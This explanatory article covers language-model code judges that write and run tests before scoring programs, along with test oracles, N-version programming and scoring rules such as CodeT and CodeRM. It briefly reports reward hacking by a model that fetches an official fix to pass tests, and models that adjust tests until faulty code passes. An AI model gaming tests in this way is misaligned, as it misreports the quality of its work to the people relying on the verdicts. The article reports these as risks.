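# Judges that write and execute tests before scoring generated code

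## What a code judge does and why it runs the program

A code judge is a language model, or a system built around one, that evaluates a computer program. It receives a description of what the program should do and the program itself (the candidate), and returns a verdict such as "correct", "incorrect" or a score out of five. A reading judge decides from the text alone. An executing judge also runs the candidate before deciding, usually on tests it has written for that task.

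Such systems are in demand because language models now write more code than people can check by hand. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in October 2025 OpenAI's automatic code reviewer, which can search a whole code base and run code, handled more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company.

### Scores, preferences and verdicts

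Models that score the output of other models became common through the training of chatbots. A reward model, as described by Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers, one marked as better, until the better answer tends to get the higher number. In the standard version, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that answer *i* beats answer *j* depends only on the gap between their scores:

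$$P(i > j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Two programs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher scorer's chance to about 73%. Adding ten points to every score leaves these chances the same, so the scores rank programs but don't show whether the top one works. To judge correctness, developers can instead train an outcome reward model on answers labelled right or wrong and treat its output as the probability that an answer is right.

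A language-model judge, often called "LLM-as-a-judge", can work without special training. The user gives an ordinary language model judging instructions, the task and one or more answers. Under a well-known prompt that Lambert reproduces, the model must briefly compare two answers, avoid being swayed by their order or length, and end with A, B or C, where C means a tie. Software researchers have quickly adopted the method. In *From Code to Courtroom*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) found 42 software-engineering studies that used it by August 2025, and in 27 of them the models assessed generated code. Some of these judges also receive a reference solution, a program already accepted as correct, but many work without one.

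Verdicts come in several forms. A pointwise judge scores one candidate, typically on a scale such as one to five, as *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) describes. A pairwise judge picks the better of two candidates, and a listwise judge picks the best from a longer list. A judge can also simply accept or reject a program, as in programming contests. The choice of form matters more for code than for essays, because a pairwise judge that sees two broken programs must still prefer one or call a tie, and its preference can be reasonable even when neither program is usable.

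Developers mostly want these verdicts for best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N candidates for one task and the judge picks one for the user. If the judge gives scores, it picks the highest-scoring candidate. If it gives pairwise preferences, it can find a winner through successive comparisons. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a procedure that shuffles the answers, compares two, and then compares each winner with the next answer, for a total of N − 1 comparisons. A correct program that loses one comparison is eliminated. Best-of-N selection does not change the model that wrote the candidates.

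In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and the judge gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely and low-reward ones less likely.

### One small function, judged in five steps

Most of the tests that an executing judge writes are unit tests. A unit test here is an input paired with the output a correct program should give. In Python it is often an assert statement, which stops the program if a condition is false. The judge runs the candidate in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program that deletes files or never finishes can do little harm.

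Take a user who asks for a function that returns the median of a list. The median is the middle number once the list is in order. If the list has an even number of elements, it is the average of the two middle numbers, as the programming site Invent with Python explains in its own exercise on the subject. A model replies with this:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
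```

Lemmy (2018), in *Why is this code wrong?*, posted a function with the same fault on the Python Forum as a homework quiz. The function sorts the list and takes the element halfway along. Python counts positions from zero, so in a list of three the function takes position 1, which is the middle. In a list of four it takes position 2, the upper of the two middle numbers, instead of averaging the two.

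A judge that only reads the code may well pass this. The code is short, looks like an experienced programmer's work, and gives the right answer when traced on a three-element list. A strong current model would probably catch such a well-known bug by reading, but the same bug is harder to see in two hundred lines of code.

An executing judge reads the task, writes test inputs and expected outputs, runs the candidate code, interprets any failures and then gives a verdict.

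To read the task, the judge works out what every correct answer must do, including what the request only implies. This user asked for a "median" without mentioning lists of even length, but the definition of a median includes the rule for them. The judge also has to notice what the request leaves open, which here includes what the function should return for an empty list.

Then the judge writes the tests. Inputs are fairly easy to think of, such as a single number, a short unsorted list, or a list of even length. Expected outputs are harder because the judge has no trusted program to produce them, which testers call the oracle problem. The judge can at least calculate them instead of guessing. *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators* (2024) includes a prompt that demonstrates this with a median function. For the input [1, 3, 2, 5], the worked example sorts the list in Python, checks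 that the length is even, and averages the two middle numbers to get 2.5 before writing the assertion.

Suppose the judge has written five tests. Running the candidate on them gives:

| Input | Expected output | Candidate's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [7] | 7 | 7 | pass |
| [3, 1, 2] | 2 | 2 | pass |
| [5, 2, 2, 1] | 2 | 2 | pass |
| [1, 3, 2, 5] | 2.5 | 3 | fail |
| [] | None | error | fail |

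The third test uses a list of even length, but the candidate still passes. The two middle numbers are equal, so taking the upper one gives the right answer. To expose the fault, the judge needs a list of even length whose middle numbers differ.

The judge needs to interpret the two failures, since either the code or the test could be wrong. For [1, 3, 2, 5], it can check the definition of the median. The middle numbers are 2 and 3, and their average is 2.5, so the test is correct. For the empty list, the exercise at Invent with Python does require None, although the sentence with that requirement mistakenly calls the function "mode", which shows that specifications can contain errors too. But this user didn't ask for None, so the judge made up a requirement and should drop the test.

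That leaves one valid failure, which is enough for the judge to reject the candidate. The judge can report [1, 3, 2, 5] as a counterexample, a legal input on which anyone can rerun the program and see it fail. An acceptance would have had weaker support because, as *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out, failing to find a counterexample does not establish that a program is correct. With only the first three tests, this judge would have accepted a broken function.

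Real systems seldom go through the steps once and in order. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that reasons in words, writes code, reads the output and reasons again, with up to three code runs before its verdict. ARBITER, a system by Deng and colleagues, works on contest problems. It gets the problem statement, the candidate and a sandbox in which it can write and run any tests, but it has no access to the contest's official tests or a reference solution. It then submits a verdict, a written diagnosis and, for most kinds of failure, a small program that prints an input meant to make the candidate fail.

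### Tests that someone else supplied

Programming contests usually grade programs by running them. According to *AutoCode* (2025), the contest system runs each submission on stored inputs, compares the outputs with known right answers, and accepts the program only if it passes every test within the time and memory limits. HumanEval, a widely used benchmark for code-writing models, works similarly. It consists of 164 hand-written Python problems, each with hidden tests, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). Supplied tests can also serve as a training reward. In Lambert's example, a Fibonacci function earns a reward of 1 if it returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10, and nothing otherwise.

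An executing judge uses much the same machinery but writes its own tests for the task at hand, whereas a supplied suite is prepared in advance and grades every candidate with the same tests. The judge often writes its tests after it has seen the candidate, so it can target details of the code. For example, if the code contains `len(ordered) // 2`, the judge can test lists of even length.

The disadvantage is that nobody has checked the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how builders of training tasks validate a supplied suite for software repairs by confirming that its tests fail on the buggy version and pass on the version with the known fix. A judge given a new request has no known fix to try its tests on. Supplied suites can still let wrong programs through, however. HumanEval+, an extended version of the HumanEval benchmark, adds roughly 764 tests to each problem, and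 *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* reports that these substantially reduce the number of wrong programs that pass.

Research papers often use both kinds of test at once, which can be confusing. In Deng and colleagues' work, the judge, ARBITER, grades programs without seeing the official contest tests. The researchers use those tests to check whether its verdicts were right.

Outside contests and benchmarks, code usually comes without a test suite. He and colleagues note that test-based grading takes substantial human effort to design thorough tests and set up an environment where the code will run. Someone who asks a chatbot for a script to rename photographs has done neither. Professional code is often no better documented for testing. Trębacz and colleagues describe the code changes given to their reviewer as ambiguous and often incompletely specified. They found that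 a GPT-5 reviewer with full repository access and the ability to run code caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Because the reviewer had both advantages at once, it is hard to say how much of the gain came from running the code.

### What a wrong verdict costs

A judge can falsely accept a wrong program or falsely reject a correct one. The harm from each error depends on how the judge is used. In best-of-N selection, a false acceptance may give the user a broken program, while a false rejection does no harm as long as another correct candidate is selected. When a model is revising its own code, a false acceptance can end the revision before the bug is fixed, as Deng and colleagues observe.

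False alarms are a greater worry than missed bugs for a tool that comments on people's code. Trębacz and colleagues treat a comment as worth making only if the expected benefit of catching a real bug exceeds the effort of checking the comment plus the expected harm of a false alarm. They knowingly let some bugs through to keep developers' trust. But they tolerate over-sensitive checks in training, where they consider it more important to catch as many mistakes as possible.

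That tolerance has a price. In reinforcement learning, *The Verification Horizon* warns, false acceptances reinforce incorrect behaviour and false rejections penalise correct behaviour. A little arithmetic shows how. Xu and colleagues, like many others, use a training method that makes several attempts at each task and weighs every attempt against its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

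Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt *i*, and a positive $A_i$ makes that attempt more likely in future. For example, one of eight attempts at the median function might be correct, with the judge giving 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. If every verdict is right, $A_i$ is about +2.65 for the correct attempt and about −0.38 for each of the others. If the judge also accepts the version that mishandles even lists, $A_i$ is about +1.73 for both accepted programs. Training then reinforces the buggy program as strongly as the correct one, and reinforces the correct one less than before. If the judge rejects the correct program along with the rest, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the task.

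Gaps in a fixed test suite let the same wrong programs pass every time they appear, so the resulting errors don't cancel out over a long training run, as random mistakes partly would. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect in a preregistered experiment and found a small average harm of 0.20 percentage points, with an upper bound of 0.75, on held-out problems scored with a larger set of tests. The leaky tests did reward real bugs, and they inflated the measured results. Replacing them with a far larger suite removed the inflation but added little ability at the scale of the experiment. The experiment studied naturally occurring gaps in supplied tests, so it is only indirect evidence about judges that write their own. It also doesn't cover a model that looks for gaps, for instance by fetching the official fix from the internet, which *The Verification Horizon* counts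 as a special case of false acceptance.

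## Where the expected output of a test comes from

Testers struggled to find expected outputs long before language models began writing tests. A test oracle is any procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. William Howden introduced the term in 1978, according to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), a survey of 694 publications. Much of the early work on testing assumed that the tester had an oracle, an assumption Elaine Weyuker challenged in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982). She called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if checking its output would take an extraordinary amount of time. Such programs are common because people often write a program to get an answer they don't already have.

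Barr and colleagues define two ways in which an oracle can be reliable. Let *a* be a test run, meaning an input together with the program's behaviour on it. *D(a)* means that the oracle accepts the run, and *G(a)* means that the behaviour really is correct:

$$\text{sound: } D(a) \Rightarrow G(a) \qquad\qquad \text{complete: } G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$$

A sound oracle never accepts wrong behaviour, and a complete one never rejects correct behaviour. In general, an oracle can't be both. An oracle may return no verdict for some inputs, or return a probability instead of a yes or no.

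### Kinds of oracle

The survey sorts the literature into four groups. The largest, with 317 publications, covers specified oracles, which are formal statements of what a program must do. For a program that squares its input *i*, the statement *o = i²* determines whether any output *o* is correct, but few testers in industry have a specification this exact.

Another 245 publications cover derived oracles, which testers obtain from other material such as documentation or an earlier version of the program. If a developer rewrites a payroll program to make it faster, the old version can supply the expected pay for every employee. Weyuker also described the pseudo-oracle, a separately written program for the same task. The tester runs both programs on the same inputs and investigates any difference.

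Implicit oracles (76 publications) need no knowledge of the task. They rely on signs that are almost always bad, such as a crash, a memory leak or a program that hangs. But an error is sometimes the correct behaviour. *TOGA* (Dinella, Ryan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a stack, a list from which a program removes the most recently added item. Trying to remove an item from an empty stack should raise an exception.

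The remaining 56 publications deal with cases where there is no automatic oracle and a human has to check the output. People can use informal expectations and knowledge of the subject to catch errors that no specification mentions, such as a timetable in which a bus arrives before it leaves. But checking thousands of outputs by eye is slow and expensive.

### Metamorphic relations

A tester who doesn't know what one output should be may still know how two outputs must relate. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation, and T. Y. Chen proposed testing with them in 1998. The standard example is a program that calculates sines to 100 significant figures. Few testers could say what the hundredth digit of sin 1.234 should be. But for every *x*,

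$$\sin(\pi - x) = \sin x$$

so the tester can run the program on 1.234 and again on π − 1.234, which is about 1.908. If the outputs differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault.

A program that returned zero for every input would also satisfy this relation, so passing is weak evidence. The tester has to choose relations that the likely faults would break. Two relations miss the fault in the median function from the previous section, which takes the upper of the two middle numbers. Shuffling the list leaves its output unchanged, and adding 10 to every number raises its output by 10, just as with a correct median. A third relation exposes the fault. Changing the sign of every number should change the sign of the median, but the function returns 3 for [1, 3, 2, 5] and −2 for [−1, −3, −2, −5]. The tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without working out that the true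 median of the first list is 2.5.

### Separate authors, same mistakes

A second program is a good oracle only if the two programs seldom make the same mistake. If each fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. N-version programming relies on this reasoning. Several teams each write their own version of a program, and the system uses the majority output. Some engineers also proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions and treating any output the versions agreed on as correct.

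Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for part of a hypothetical anti-missile system. The program reads radar data, decides whether to launch an interceptor, and produces 241 yes-or-no results. The students worked separately in Pascal, with 15 sample inputs and outputs for debugging. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because using the same set for every program might have filtered out shared faults.

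The researchers ran the finished programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program. A crash or any difference in the 241 results counted as a failure. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and another 17 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs.

Independent programs would still fail together occasionally by chance. If program *i* has failure rate $p_i$, the probability that two or more fail on the same input is

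$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - p_j)$$

If programs fail independently, the probability that two or more fail on the same input is one minus the combined probability that none fails or exactly one does. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, gives the expected number of such inputs as about 127 in a million. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed.

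Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. The shared faults appeared at both universities, so common teaching doesn't explain them. The researchers didn't blame the specification either, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

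The experiment used one fairly small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson called their criticisms inaccurate in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it was useless.

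Language models show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five coding agents running a total of 23 models, and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-test screen, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs used the circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them. Using another programming language often didn't help. Of 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

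A majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Most of that reduction came from outvoting one very poor program, which had failed 10,469 times. A vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

These results suggest that using one model to write both the code and the tests is risky. Suppose the code and the expected outputs are each wrong on 10% of inputs. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of inputs. If they come from the same misunderstanding, both could be wrong on as many as 10%, and the tests will pass wherever the wrong answers match. For example, a model that thinks the median of an even-length list is the upper middle number will write 3 instead of 2.5 as the expected output for [1, 3, 2, 5], and its faulty function will pass. Neither experiment measured a model testing its own code, but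 if models from different companies share mistakes, a single model probably repeats its own at least as often.

### Testing what the code should do or what it does

A test is even less independent if its expected output comes from the program itself. Dinella and colleagues imagine a stack whose "pop" operation, which should remove an item, does nothing. A test adds one item, calls pop and checks whether the stack is empty, which it should be. But EvoSuite, a widely used test generator for Java, treats the current code as correct. It runs the program, records that the stack still contains an item, and produces a test that requires this. The faulty program therefore passes a test that a repaired version would fail.

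Tests that record a program's current behaviour are called regression tests. They warn developers when a later change alters something that used to work, but are useless for judging whether a new program is correct, because a program will normally pass any test copied from its own output.

TOGA, built by Dinella and colleagues, was an early attempt to predict the intended result with neural networks. The test generator EvoSuite supplied a sequence of calls to the program, without the expected result. A small language model called CodeBERT then used the calls, the method's signature and any documentation to predict whether an exception should occur. If it predicted no exception, templates produced a shortlist of checks, such as "the result is true" or "the result equals 0", and another CodeBERT model ranked them. TOGA found 57 of the 835 real bugs from Java projects in Defects4J, including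 30 that no other tool in the comparison found.

Later evaluations were much less favourable. Hossain, Filieri and colleagues (2023), in *Neural-Based Test Oracle Generation*, found that 67% of those bugs caused an exception as soon as the calls ran, so finding them required no predicted output. On a larger set of Java programs, more than 47% of TOGA's assertions were wrong, and 93% of the wrong equality checks used a guessed value of 0 or 1. The correct assertions increased the number of faults detected by only 0.3%.

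In *Towards More Realistic Evaluation for Neural Test Oracle Generation*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) found that the original evaluation of TOGA, a neural test oracle generator, had generated its calls from the repaired version of each program. A developer looking for the bug would not have that version. When they used the buggy version instead, the average number of bugs found fell from 104 to 64, and a developer would have had to check more than 260 failing tests to find one that revealed a bug. A baseline that simply assumed no test should raise an exception found 61% of the bugs that TOGA found, with twice the precision.

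Today's language models can work out far more complicated expected results than TOGA's templates allowed, but tools often show them the code being tested. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reports that 75% of the model-based oracle generators it reviewed put the program in the prompt, while 30% included a specification and 20% included documentation. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025) describes one tool, AugmenTest, that prompts a model to infer the intended behaviour from documentation and developers' comments.

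Faulty code can lead a model to reject a correct test. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, showed four models correct assertions and asked whether they were correct. With the full class and its documentation in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of them when the code was correct and 47% when it contained a small bug. The other three models also did worse with buggy code. In a related experiment, replacing descriptive names with labels such as "test0" and "var0" lowered accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, which suggests that the models inferred part of the intended meaning from the names. These are old models that had to answer in one word, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well a current judge would do if it could reason and run code.

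Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied tests that a model wrote from faulty code. They took 145 past changes to three large Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and inserted small faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the old code, the faulty new code and the difference between them. It had up to six turns to write a test that covered the changed lines and passed. The researchers then ran each test on both the faulty and the correct version:

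| Faulty code | Correct code | Type of test | Share, by project |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | reveals the fault | 2.4–4.8% |
| passes | fails | enforces the fault | 8.4–16.9% |
| passes | passes | misses the fault | 41.4–69.5% |
| fails | fails | invalid | 15.9–37.0% |

In one SciPy example, the inserted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error. The model wrote a test that required the error. The setup encourages this by telling the model to revise its test until the faulty code passes. The figures therefore reflect the danger of that procedure more than what the model would have expected from the documentation alone. A judge that "repairs" its tests until the candidate passes would run the same risk.

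### What a judge can use when it has only the task

A judge with a task description and a candidate, but no supplied tests or reference solution, can still use some version of most of these oracles:

| Kind of oracle | What the judge can use | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The task description, with any examples it contains | The description leaves a case open, or the judge misreads it |
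| Second program | A simple solution that the judge writes, or other candidates | The programs share a mistake |
| Earlier version | The old code, if the task is to change an existing program | The old code has bugs, or the task changes that behaviour |
| Metamorphic relation | A rule from the subject, such as the effect of changing signs on a median | A wrong program also obeys the rule |
| Implicit signs | Crashes and endless loops in the sandbox | Many wrong answers cause neither, and some exceptions are correct |
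| Human | The model's own sense of what the user would expect | The user wanted something else |

The judge has to start from the task description, because even a second program or a metamorphic relation depends on reading it correctly. Worked examples in it are especially useful because they give the judge expected outputs that it didn't have to invent.

The judge should get the expected output from the task description, preferably before it sees what the candidate's code returns, though it can use that code to choose inputs. For harder problems, the judge can write a slow program that tries every possibility and use it to calculate the expected outputs. This program is less likely to repeat a mistake in a clever algorithm, but it will repeat any misreading of the task by the judge.

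## Scoring candidates by the tests they pass

A judge choosing among several candidates can run each one on every test and record the results in a table, with a row for each candidate and a column for each test. Some of the tests' expected outputs are probably wrong, and the wrong ones aren't marked. A scoring rule uses the table to give each candidate a single score, and the judge keeps the highest-scoring candidate.

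Filling in the table takes time. *CodeScaler* (2026) gives the total for N candidates and M tests as

$$N \cdot T_{\text{gen}} + M \cdot T_{\text{test-gen}} + N \cdot M \cdot T_{\text{exec}}$$

where the three times are those for writing a candidate, writing a test and running one candidate on one test. Doubling both N and M doubles the writing but quadruples the runs. Even so, writing the tests can be the main cost. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) describes a setup that requested 100 batches of tests for each short problem but only 20 for each contest problem, because longer problems made the tests much more expensive to write.

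### Three scoring rules

The simplest rule counts the tests that each candidate passes. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, use it in a system called CodeRM. If $r_{i,j}$ is 1 when candidate *i* passes test *j* and 0 when it fails, the judge picks the candidate with the highest total:

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{M} r_{i,j}$$

A "test" in CodeRM is a set of several inputs with expected outputs, and a candidate earns the point only if it gets all of them right. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) still scores candidates by counting the tests they pass, using a pool of tests written for all the candidates. It warns that this works only if the tests are mostly correct and can tell candidates apart.

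CodeT, a method that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, developed at Microsoft, also looks at how many candidates behave alike. It groups the candidates that pass exactly the same tests. If $S_x$ is the set of candidates in a group and $S_y$ is the set of tests they pass, the group's score is

$$f(S) = |S_x| \cdot |S_y|$$

The judge then takes any candidate from the top group. The method assumes that the model produces its programs and tests independently of each other, and that two wrong programs will rarely pass the same set of tests by chance.

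MBR-Exec, from Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, needs no expected outputs. It runs the candidates on a few inputs and picks the one whose outputs differ least from everyone else's. ("MBR" stands for minimum Bayes risk, an older method of choosing among possible translations.) For candidates *p* and *q* and a set of inputs *T*, the disagreement can be hard or soft:

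$$\ell_{\text{hard}}(p,q) = \max_{t \in T} \mathbb{1}[p(t) \neq q(t)] \qquad \ell_{\text{soft}}(p,q) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \mathbb{1}[p(t) \neq q(t)]$$

Hard disagreement is 1 if two candidates' outputs differ on any input. Soft disagreement is the share of inputs on which they differ. The judge adds up each candidate's disagreements with the others and picks the candidate with the lowest total. A candidate that crashes matches no other candidate, including others that crash. Ties go to the candidate the model gave the highest probability.

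### An example in which the rules disagree

Suppose a model has written five versions of the median function, and the judge has four tests:

| Candidates | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Tests passed | CodeT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | pass | pass | pass | fail | 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| D, E | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 |

Counting picks D or E, while CodeT picks A, B or C. Which choice is right depends on test 4. If its input is [1, 3, 2, 5] and its expected output is 2.5, the test is correct, and A, B and C may all have the familiar bug of returning the upper middle number. But a model that misunderstands medians could have written 3 as the expected output. Then A, B and C fail because they correctly return 2.5, and D and E pass because they have the bug. The table of passes and failures is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which choice is right.

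Counting passed tests therefore relies on test 4 being correct. CodeT allows three matching programs to outweigh one test, which is reasonable if wrong programs rarely fail in the same way. But this bug is common, so wrong programs probably often share it.

MBR-Exec uses only the input of test 4 and ignores its expected output. All five candidates agree on the first three inputs. If A, B and C also give the same answer on the fourth, each disagrees with two other candidates, while D and E each disagree with three, so A, B and C win. If A, B and C gave three different answers, each would disagree with all four others, and D and E would win because they would still disagree with only three. CodeT would group A, B and C together in both cases, because a pass/fail table doesn't record which wrong answer a program gave.

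The scores in this example are close enough that a small change to the formula reverses the ranking. In their experiments, Chen, Zhang and colleagues used the square root of the group size, because they considered passing more tests to be better evidence than having more programs that behave alike. The trio then scores √3 × 3 ≈ 5.20 and the pair √2 × 4 ≈ 5.66, so this version of CodeT ranks the pair first, as counting does.

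### What happened with real programs

CodeT's developers also tried each half of the score on its own. For every HumanEval problem, one of OpenAI's early Codex models wrote 100 programs and up to 500 tests. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the chosen program was correct:

| Model | Single attempt | Tests passed only | Group size only | CodeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 | 33.5 | 29.9 | 41.2 | 44.5 |
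| code-davinci-001 | 39.0 | 35.0 | 44.4 | 50.2 |
| code-davinci-002 | 47.0 | 58.4 | 55.9 | 65.8 |

With the two weaker models, scoring candidates by the number of tests they passed did worse than generating a single program. The strongest model wrote better tests, and with it, counting passed tests did better than scoring by group size.

Each rule fails on some problems. In one task, programs had to detect whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. Six wrong programs, which only checked for a withdrawal, passed 255 tests, while 79 correct programs passed 248. CodeT selected a correct program, but counting passed tests would have selected a wrong one. In another task, programs had to check whether the length of a string is prime. CodeT ranked 20 programs that mishandled one-character strings above nine correct ones, although the correct ones passed more tests (222 against 205).

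In a third problem, removing the vowels from a text, the square root changes which group wins. The 31 correct programs passed 170 tests, and 41 programs that didn't handle capital letters passed 147. The published formula would give 5,270 to the correct group and 6,027 to the incorrect one. With the square root, the correct group wins by about 947 to 941.

Selecting candidates by how well their outputs agree can work with few inputs. Shi and colleagues tested MBR-Exec on Spider, a benchmark in which the model writes database queries. A randomly chosen query was right 48.5% of the time. Picking among 25 queries by their results on a single database raised this to 63.6%. On short Python problems, two inputs were clearly better than one, but a third made no significant difference.

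They found no significant difference between hard and soft disagreement either, but they used at most three inputs, which left little room for one. Hard disagreement becomes a problem as the number of inputs grows, because two programs that agree on 95% of inputs have only about an 8% chance of agreeing on all of 50 random ones. Correct programs can also disagree on cases the task doesn't specify, such as the median of an empty list. Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* that soft similarity gives a less noisy estimate. In their experiments with seven recent open-weight models, soft versions of all three rules did better.

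Rules that use only the candidates' outputs also have a weakness, because programs that always return 0, or always return nothing, agree with one another perfectly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that such programs formed large groups when they clustered candidates by output. Checking candidates against expected outputs removes most of these programs, even when the expected outputs are mediocre.

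### CodeRM: a hundred tests per problem

Ma and colleagues investigated whether a judge can make up for unreliable tests by writing more of them. In a pilot study on HumanEval+, one model wrote 200 candidates for each problem and another wrote 100 tests. The researchers then repeatedly drew smaller samples of both to see how often the candidate that passed the most tests was correct.

More tests helped with every combination of models tried. When GPT-4o wrote the tests, the gain was 11 percentage points for programs by Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, and 5 points for the larger Llama 3 70B. The gains were largest on problems that the models rarely solved. Writing more tests also partly made up for using a weaker test writer. Google's Gemma 2 27B was far behind Llama 3.1 70B when each wrote one test, but about level when each wrote 100.

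Generating a hundred tests with a large model takes a lot of compute, so the team trained a smaller model, CodeRM-8B, to write them. They started with programming questions that had accepted solutions and removed those unsuited to unit tests, such as tasks involving randomness. Llama 3.1 70B wrote tests for the rest. Because the team trusted the accepted solutions, they treated any test that failed on one as faulty and gave the result to Llama, which corrected the test.

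They then ran the tests on wrong programs from a weaker model, threw out any tests those programs passed, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. On MBPP+, a set of short Python exercises with extra tests, this training improved accuracy by 3.0 points over the untrained model, compared with 1.7 points when the tests weren't filtered this way.

The main experiment used 100 candidates and 100 tests per problem. Each cell shows the percentage of correct programs when the judge picks at random, followed by the percentage when it counts passes on CodeRM-8B's tests:

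| Model that wrote the programs | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6 → 72.0 | 49.2 → 66.7 | 12.0 → 15.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7 → 78.7 | 69.3 → 72.4 | 25.3 → 27.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.8 → 78.0 | 70.5 → 76.0 | 20.6 → 21.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.0 → 86.4 | 71.6 → 75.2 | 34.8 → 39.2 |

Except for GPT-4o-mini, the gains were much smaller on LiveCodeBench, which consists of harder contest problems. All these models date from 2023 and 2024. Current models get far more programs right at the first attempt, so the size of these gains is weak evidence of how much the method would help today.

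CodeRM-8B's choices beat those of CodeT in all twelve comparisons. This doesn't by itself show that counting passes is a better selection rule, because the tests also differed. CodeT used single test cases, while CodeRM used bundles of cases that the model wrote after seeing a candidate. *Code-A1* (2026), which counts passes for 16 candidates on 16 sets of tests, shows the test writer only the task, so the writer can't copy a candidate's bugs.

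A single test from the small model, CodeRM-8B, classified 69.6% of programs correctly, compared with 73.7% for one from Llama 3.1 70B. With 100 tests, CodeRM-8B was ahead by 80.5% to 78.3%. Ma and colleagues suggest that its tests were more varied.

They also tried giving harder problems more of a fixed budget. A small classifier reads the language model's internal activations and predicts λ, the share of attempts at the problem that will succeed. The value of spending *b* units on the problem is then

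$$q(b) = 1 - (1 - \lambda)^b$$

and each new unit goes wherever it adds most. For an easy problem with λ = 0.9, a second unit adds 0.09. For a harder one with λ = 0.3 it adds 0.21, so the harder problem gets it. A nearly hopeless problem with λ = 0.01 gains only about 0.01 from each unit and has to wait.

The improvement over an equal split was small, at most about half a percentage point on MBPP+. One likely reason is that the formula gives the chance that at least one of *b* attempts at the problem succeeds. That is useful for deciding how many candidates to write, but a second test doesn't have the same effect as a second attempt. The researchers acknowledge that the formula may not suit tests.

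### When more tests help, and when they don't

Extra tests help most when their errors are unrelated. With only three tests, one wrong expected output can decide which of two candidates wins, but among a hundred it hardly matters if the other errors don't all favor the same candidate. The gains shrink as more tests are added. With code-davinci-002, CodeT solved 56.5% of HumanEval problems using ten tests per problem, 65.5% using up to 150, and 65.8% using up to 500.

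Adding more tests doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. If six of ten tests on even-length lists expect the upper middle number, the buggy median wins by six to four, and with a thousand such tests it would win by about 600 to 400. Something similar happened when Codex wrote programs to find the smallest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. Sixteen programs based on a misreading of the task passed 102 tests, while seven correct ones passed 96, so both counting and CodeT ranked the wrong group higher. For 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, code-cushman-001 wrote at least one correct program that wasn't in CodeT's top group. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attributed about 80% of these cases to the model's failure to understand the task.

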